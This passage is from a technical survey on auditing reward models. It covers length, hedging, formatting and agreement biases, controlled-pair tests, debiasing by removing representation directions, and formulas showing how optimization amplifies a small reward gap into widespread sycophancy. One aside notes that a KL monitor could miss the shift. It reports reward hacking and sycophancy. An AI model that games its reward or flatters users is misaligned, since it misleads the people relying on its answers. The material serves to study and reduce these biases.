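HANS suggests a way to test the raters too. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the HANS pairs to crowd workers, who were right 75% of the time when the correct label was entailment and 77% when it was not, so the suspected rule did not explain their mistakes. An auditor can do the same with preference pairs whose better answer is known. If raters choose correctly 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 40% when the shorter one is, they too are using length as a shortcut.

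Filtering is also riskier for preference data than for NLI. In NLI, the examples that a shortcut gets wrong are usually sound, but in preference data they can include many labeling errors. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 70% of pairs, and raters choose the wrong answer at random in 20%. The shorter answer then wins 38% of comparisons. If developers keep only these, because length fails to predict them, 37% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the errors all favor the longer answer, every remaining label is correct, but only 10% of the data is left. In both cases the shorter answer wins every remaining comparison, so the reward model learns to favor shorter answers.

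A small shortcut also matters more in preference data than on a benchmark. On a benchmark, a rule that is right 54.3% of the time barely inflates the score, because the model can't change the test questions. But a policy writes its own answers and can add headings and lists to all of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 59.5% corresponds to a score lead of about 0.38, which the policy can gain on nearly every prompt through optimization. *A Long Way to Go* found that longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained during training on two of its three datasets.

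## Testing a reward model with controlled pairs of answers

A shortcut in the preference data matters only if the reward model has learned it. An auditor can check by writing pairs of answers that differ in a single feature and comparing their scores. The test works on a finished reward model, even if the auditor has never seen its training data.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Ending the false sentence with a decorative remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score to 4.66, a far larger change than the error had caused.

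### How the test works

The auditor starts with questions whose answers can be checked, so that the correct ranking doesn't depend on raters. Next, the auditor writes down how an unbiased reward model should rank the answers, then produces versions of each answer that differ in one feature, such as length, but not in content or correctness. Finally, the auditor scores every version with the reward model and counts how often the scores break the expected ranking.

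Testers need to rank the answers in each pair before they see the reward model's scores, because almost any result is easy to defend afterwards. For example, someone could justify a higher score for a long answer by calling it thorough, or a lower score by calling it wordy.

Such a test can expose systematic label errors, but it doesn't reveal the cause of a failure. A reward model that favors flattery would fail in the same way whether it learned this from its raters or from an accidental pattern in the data.

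Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of those led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is a 2023 model that the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa. Most of the questions came from four benchmarks: PlausibleQA (general knowledge), BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU (57 academic subjects).

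### From rewarding length to penalizing it

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on GSM8K, because a correct solution to a math problem can be short or long. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is in its original or expanded form.

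| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for long text rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models preferred short text, and padding lowered the AllenAI model's score by 25 points. The developers of these four models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

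It is reasonable to give a padded solution a lower score, but not to rank it below a wrong one. Some of the drop would be deserved, though, if the rewriting introduced mistakes. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length, which is evidence against a general length penalty. Their rank correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations don't prove a bias toward length, because longer answers in that benchmark may be better.

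### Hedged answers

To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the added expression of uncertainty. They set out the following ranking for a reward model that is capable of the task:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

For the coat with two 20% discounts, the best answer is a plain "64 dollars", followed by a hedged "64 dollars", a hedged "60 dollars" and a plain "60 dollars".

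The models generally scored plain correct answers above hedged correct ones, as they should, but they also scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the hedged wrong answer scored higher less than 40% of the time. For Skywork-Llama-8B on GSM8K, it scored higher 0.7% of the time.

Hedging could also make a reward model score a correct answer below a wrong one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs.

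Part of the required ranking is open to dispute, since a developer might see little value in hedging a wrong answer to a quiz question. A reward model that scores a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is hedged is much harder to defend. The result fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, but it doesn't show that these models learned to penalize hedging from raters.

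### Agreement, the order of options and model style

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score without help. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. A reward model should favor every correct suggestion and no incorrect one. The models favored incorrect suggestions on 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of questions, even though they had scored the correct option highest without the suggestion. DeBERTa favored correct suggestions only 60% of the time, while the newer models did so 84% to almost 100% of the time.

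The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. When the options were listed in a sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first. On GSM8K, accuracy differed between these two positions by 37 percentage points for DeBERTa and 24 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The effect varied by subject, and Skywork-Llama-8B showed none on BigBench.

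Fein and colleagues last tested whether the reward models preferred the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the answers' rewards. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

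Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the reward. The evidence is weaker than for the other biases because this test did not hold quality fixed, and text typical of one model may also be better.

### Removing a bias from the model's internal representation

Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this representation that corresponds to each bias. For hedging, they averaged the representations of hedged answers and of plain answers, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from every new answer before scoring it:

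$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along $p$ remains. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, so the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $w \cdot p$ is −2, and $p \cdot h$ is 1.5 for a hedged answer and 0.2 for the same answer without the hedge. This direction then lowers the hedged answer's score by 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 points relative to the unhedged one, and the correction removes this penalty. The method requires no retraining, and most tests need only a few hundred labeled examples.

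The correction worked well for hedging. It reduced the average penalty on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Corrected reward models usually preferred the hedged answer on questions they had answered wrongly and the plain one on questions they had answered correctly.

Correcting for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. It lowered DeBERTa's from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2 points. The correction also reduced the effect of option order in some models but not all.

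Combining the length, order and hedging corrections barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss, so smaller declines, such as the AllenAI model's drop from 79.8% to 77.9%, could pass their test. A stable average also doesn't show that the policy will behave better, because correcting one bias can redirect optimization toward another, as Lamparth and colleagues warn.

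The correction did not reliably reduce sycophancy. On BigBench, it lowered the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the correction.

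Fein and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal representations. The classifiers separated long answers from short ones with scores of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.49 to 0.77 when separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, which may explain why removing one also removes the other.

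Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant, but they report no attempt to correct it. After they removed one direction, a classifier detected style no better than it detected length, so there is little reason to treat the two differently.

### Which features a reward model absorbs

Controlled pairs test one suspected feature at a time. A regression on the reward model's own scores can screen many features at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

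$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, is the change in score associated with a feature when the other labeled features stay the same.

Of two OpenAssistant reward models, only one had HH-RLHF in its training data. Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the model without this data and 2.09 in the model with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These imprints are correlations, so a large one for an unwanted feature doesn't prove a bias, but it is a reason to test for one with controlled pairs.

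SEAL's second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of training pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It was 26%. On 8% of pairs, the reward model trained without HH-RLHF matched the human choice, but the one trained with it did not.

The name suggests that the reward model is at fault, but this is often unclear. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time when both models disagreed with it, compared with 86% when both models agreed with it. Some of the resistance may therefore come from wrong labels. Many pairs were also too close to call, and GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of them.

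The third measure is robustness to rewriting. Revel and colleagues had a language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only changes in positive tone had a significant effect. When a chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 13%.

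### Comparing the scores with human votes

When there is no correct answer to check against, researchers can ask people to judge the same controlled pairs as the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs per feature and three human votes per pair. For each feature, it reports how often a reward model prefers the altered answer and how often the model disagrees with the human majority.

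Both figures are necessary because similar overall rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, people prefer the altered answer in pairs 1 to 50 and the model prefers it in pairs 26 to 75. Each prefers it half the time, but they disagree on 50 pairs. For flattery, the four reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs.

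The reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 13% of the time on lists, which people also liked. In the training data, raters chose the answer with more jargon in just 54.4% of the pairs where the answers differed in jargon. The reward models seem to have learned a strong preference for jargon from a slight one in the data.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not overvalued lists or flattery before, so the new data made them undervalue both.

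Because human votes are the standard here, this method can't find a bias that people share.

### Benchmarks that control for style

RM-Bench uses controlled pairs on a larger scale. For each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, it has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer is more elaborate in the "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the "hard" ones.

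| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of nearly 40 models in 2024, but it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, had the highest hard accuracy among the top 20. But it did worse on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, which suggests a bias against elaborate answers. A reward model that ignores style would score about the same at all three difficulty levels. An auditor who looks only at hard accuracy could therefore mistake a model biased against elaborate answers for an unbiased one.

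Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how well a policy performs after training. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The 0.55 correlation was based on only four reward models and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Newer reward models do better on the hard comparisons. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 69.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. By the same calculation, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in the table scored 54.7%. On chat prompts alone, though, the newer model scored only 55.0%.

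*HARVE* also introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the legal and compliance questions, two lawyers prepared good answers, and a language model added one flaw to each while keeping its length and structure. Overall, eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but one of them chose it only 21% of the time when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats.

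The same paper removes several bias directions at once from the weights $w$ instead of the representation $h$, which gives the same weighted sum. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 points. In every pair that tests for agreeing too readily with the user, the agreeable answer is the worse one, so the benchmark can't show whether the edit also penalizes justified agreement, where the correction by Fein and colleagues failed.

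Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 automatically and found that length and formatting were strong clues to the label in one part. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label correctly every time they appeared. A reward model can score well by relying on such clues, so a stable RewardBench 2 score is limited evidence that a correction did no harm.

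### How controlled pairs can mislead

A language model that rewrites an answer usually changes more than the auditor asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews, using a feature that should not matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. In one example, the original scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

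The researchers fix this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. Like the first rewrite, this one had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the effect estimated this way stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the error in the simple comparison grew.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to real reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of naturally long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Their proof assumes that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a model may add facts when it expands an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

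Artificial pairs may also be unlike anything a policy writes. The flattering answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* include lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and the paper acknowledges that its alterations may not cover the ways these features occur naturally.

Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used each reward model to pick the best. The newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length among these natural solutions, although the same models had heavily penalized padded ones. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The length penalty may therefore have little effect until a policy starts producing padded answers.

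A set of controlled pairs can only test the features someone thought to include. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and says it is unclear how well its method extends to other biases. Automated searches can find more features to test. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for new biases in language models that act as judges by altering answers and analyzing the mistakes the judges then make.

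In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare an answer that a reward model scored high with one it scored low, and to propose behaviors that might explain the difference. To check a proposal, they add the behavior to the low-scoring answer and remove it from the high-scoring one. The proposal passes if the low score rises and the high score falls. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of proposals passed, so an auditor should test a plausible explanation of a score before trusting it. A behavior that passes may also be a good one, such as showing the steps of a calculation, so someone still has to decide whether the reward model should reward it.

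## Calculating how much optimization amplifies a small bias

Controlled pairs can show that a reward model scores agreeing answers slightly above correcting ones, but they can't show how often a policy trained on those scores will agree. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas for that rate, which depends on the size of the reward gap, how often the base policy already agrees, and how hard developers optimize.

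### Why a rewarded feature spreads

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy. It is easier to work with $t = 1/\beta$, which measures optimization pressure directly. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy is the reweighting of the base policy given earlier. With $Z$ for the average of $e^{tr}$ under the base policy, it is

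$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{t}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

$$\frac{1}{t}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\right]$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_t$ itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this in the same way.

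Let $g$ be any feature of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user. Its average under the new policy is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{tr}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average gives Shapira and colleagues' main theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\, e^{tr})}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it has positive covariance with $e^{tr}$ among the base policy's own answers, whether or not the feature caused the high reward.

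Evolutionary biologists use a similar result, the Price equation, under which a trait spreads if it covaries with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy with a finite set of answers, trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The equation predicted the trait's course very well.

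For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem reduces to a rule about odds. Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{tr}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. The new share $p_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one, the last factor is $e^{t\Delta}$. This also holds when scores vary within each group, provided the two distributions are identical except for a shift of $\Delta$.

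### From 30% to 76%

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. The reward gap is 0.5, which means raters prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time, and the pressure is 4. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Optimization multiplies them by $e^{4 \times 0.5} = e^2$, or about 7.4, which gives odds of 3.17. The optimized policy therefore agrees 76% of the time.

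The KL divergence of this change is small. It equals $t$ times the new policy's average reward, minus $\log Z$, a standard identity that appears in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). If correcting answers score 0 and agreeing ones score 0.5, the divergence is 4 × 0.38 − 1.07, or about 0.45 nats, which a monitor that tracks KL divergence could easily classify as routine.

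The table shows the share of agreeing answers for other gaps and pressures, always starting from 30%. A gap of 0.24 corresponds to the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found for single features in HH-RLHF. A gap of 0.12 comes from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, in which stress moved an even split among raters by 3 points.

| Reward gap | Raters who prefer agreement | Pressure 1 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 10 |
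|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53% | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.24 | 56% | 35% | 53% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |

A pressure of 4 is low compared with those in published work. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, which means pressures of 10 to 100. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and a policy trained with $\beta$ = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

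Actual policies are usually less extreme, because training stops before reaching the ideal policy. The number also depends on the scale of the reward, since halving every score has the same effect as halving the pressure. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that stopping early does not remove the problem, because training still moves toward the same lopsided target. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear. This can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

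Amplification makes a policy more accurate than its raters when most of them are right. In the last row of the table, 62% of raters prefer the correction, and the policy nearly stops endorsing the false belief. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, which cancels out random mistakes by individual raters. On prompts where most raters are wrong, amplification makes the policy less accurate than they are.

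When pressure is weak, the formula simplifies further:

$$p_t - p \approx t\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With a gap of 0.5 and a pressure of 0.4, the approximation predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 4.4. At a pressure of 10, it predicts a rise of 105 points, which is impossible. The approximation is mainly useful for finding the direction of the change, because it depends only on the average reward of each group.

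An auditor can estimate the effect of stronger pressure without training anything. They sample many answers from the base policy, score them, mark which ones agree with the user, and weight each by $e^{tr}$. Aouad and colleagues approximated optimized policies this way, using 8,192 answers per prompt. At high pressure the estimate becomes unreliable because a few top-scoring answers carry most of the weight.

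### The same calculation for best-of-N

Best-of-N returns an answer only if the other N − 1 samples score lower. If $U(y)$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$, the chance of this is $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. With N = 4, the top answer becomes four times as common and the median answer half as common. Shapira and colleagues' theorem for best-of-N has the same form as the earlier one:

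$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four samples are corrections. The base policy in the example corrects 70% of the time, so this happens 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. The system agrees the other 76% of the time, the same rate as after reinforcement learning at a pressure of 4.

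This match depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so a gap of 0.5 has less effect if scores vary widely for other reasons. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 raises agreement from 30% to only about 41%. Reinforcement learning at a pressure of 4 would still raise it to 76%, because the two groups' distributions have the same shape.

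The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-4 gives 0.64 nats. If the base policy has only two possible answers, the true figure is 0.45, because four samples often include duplicates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the difference between the formula and the true value can be arbitrarily large.

### From the raters' preference to the reward gap

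Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. If the reward model matches the raters' choice probabilities exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't directly measure the raters' preference between the two groups.

The bias is toward whatever the user believes, so it need not favor one side of a debate. Raters might prefer agreement both when one user says a policy works and when another says it fails. Balancing the dataset between the two opinions would then leave the gap unchanged.

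Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the gap is larger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds the false belief is more likely to reward it. They did not test this, but a developer could do so by having the prompt writers and a separate group judge the same pairs.

The exact link fails when no single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. In a counterexample with four answers, raters choose A over C 41% of the time and C over D 6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would then choose A over D about 4% of the time, but they do so 13% of the time. The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting scores favor correction by 0.07. An auditor who has access to the reward model should therefore measure its gap directly rather than infer it from the votes.

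### When agreement does not spread

Agreement falls if the reward gap is negative and the two groups' scores are otherwise distributed alike. It cannot increase if the base policy never agrees, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero. The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed that a trait absent from every answer could not increase, however well it would have been rewarded.

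Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly vanishes when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. That is true at moderate pressure, but a low starting rate of agreement is weak protection against heavy optimization, because a given gap and pressure multiply the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting rate. If the base policy agrees one time in a thousand and the gap is 0.5, a pressure of 4 raises agreement to only 0.7%. A pressure of 10 multiplies the odds by 148 and raises agreement to 13%.

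Rare, strong penalties can also outweigh many mild preferences. In an earlier example, raters preferred agreement 62% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, so the average gap was slightly negative. Whether this stops agreement from spreading depends on why raters almost never preferred it on the tenth pair.

Suppose a tenth of the agreeing answers score very badly, and the corrections all score the same. Corrections then score higher on average, but this lowers agreement only at pressures below about 0.02. Stronger optimization removes the very bad answers and keeps the other agreeing ones, which still score higher than the corrections. Agreement rises from 30% to 73% at a pressure of 4. If a tenth of the corrections score very well instead, optimization favors those, and agreement nearly disappears.

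Shapira and colleagues give a related example in which the direction of the effect changes as optimization pressure rises. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If 5% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, agreement scores 0.85 higher on average. At a pressure of 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At a pressure of 4, it falls to 0.3%, because the few high-scoring corrections receive almost all the weight. An auditor who expects strong optimization should therefore check the highest-scoring answers in each group as well as the averages.

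### Tests with public reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's opinion to each question. Some prompts ended with a line like "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's position and 64 with a hidden instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. As mentioned earlier, the gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models.

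Some of the gap may come from style. The two instructions produced different styles of writing, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging, unhedged prose would appear to reward agreement. The prompts also included a few questions with no correct answer, such as one in which the user guesses the assistant's favorite color.

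The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. It divided the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative one, then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group, as the theory predicts.

This outcome partly follows from the method, because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers. It is still informative, because a gap measured on one model's artificial answers also predicted the direction for another model's natural answers. This is encouraging for auditors, who usually have to test a reward model before the final policy exists.

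Shapira and colleagues also compared two related Llama 3 models, one before and one after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy in the second. This is consistent with amplification but doesn't test the formula, because they did not train the second model against the reward models whose gaps they had measured. The formulas give the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent sycophancy from increasing, but the researchers have not tried this penalty in training.

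### Adding a format bias on purpose

A stronger test of cause and effect is to add a bias to the preference data and follow it through training. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Lists to Emojis* with bold text and bulleted or numbered lists. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example containing the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in that format, always labeling the formatted one as better.

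After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. A reward model with no format bias would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest of these additions was at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because the researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the data contradicted the biased labels. In ordinary preference data, where lists are common and are sometimes the rejected response, 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect, so the result is most relevant to features that are rare in the data.

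Zhang and colleagues then optimized policies against a reward model with both biases, which they had trained on data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. Best-of-N had a modest effect on a model that already used a lot of formatting. Choosing among up to 256 answers raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect on a model that had rarely used bold text. The researchers compared three methods. Offline DPO learned from one batch of the starting model's answers. Iterative DPO generated and scored new answers in three rounds. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, generated and scored new answers throughout training. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, with an adjustment for length.

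| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of lists by about 3.4. Yet the reward model scored the formatted answer higher almost equally often for both formats, in 83% of test pairs for bold text and 80% for lists. Those percentages don't measure how much higher the formatted answer scored. The formula for amplification uses that difference, so an auditor should record score differences as well as wins.

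The odds rule may also explain why repeated rounds had such a large effect. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty measured only how far the policy had moved within that round. In the false-belief example, each such round would multiply the odds of agreement by $e^2$, raising agreement from 30% to 76%, then to 96%, and then to more than 99%.

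The experiment doesn't show how much of the formatting came from the added pairs, because the researchers report no iterative run with an unbiased reward model. They do list an earlier policy, from *RLHF Workflow*, that started from the same model and used a reward model with no deliberately added bias. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table. In their offline tests, even the reward model trained without biased pairs increased formatting.

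Some of the improvement on AlpacaEval probably reflects the judge's bias toward certain formatting. In paired tests, GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, preferred bold text 89.5% of the time and lists about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Results were mixed on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong. Iterative DPO raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.5%, while PPO lowered it to 73.6%.

### Sycophancy without biased raters

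The theorems explain how a reward gap spreads through a policy, but the gap need not come from human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with users after each stage of training. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed about the same during later reinforcement learning.

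A GPT model had judged some of the pairs in the DPO data. The rest were "delta learning" pairs, in which the chosen answer comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. Training on the judged pairs alone reproduced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, while training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than the full dataset did. Rater bias can't explain that result, because nobody had compared the answers in the delta learning pairs. Stronger models may differ from weaker ones in ways that correlate with agreeing with the user, and DPO would reinforce those differences along with quality.

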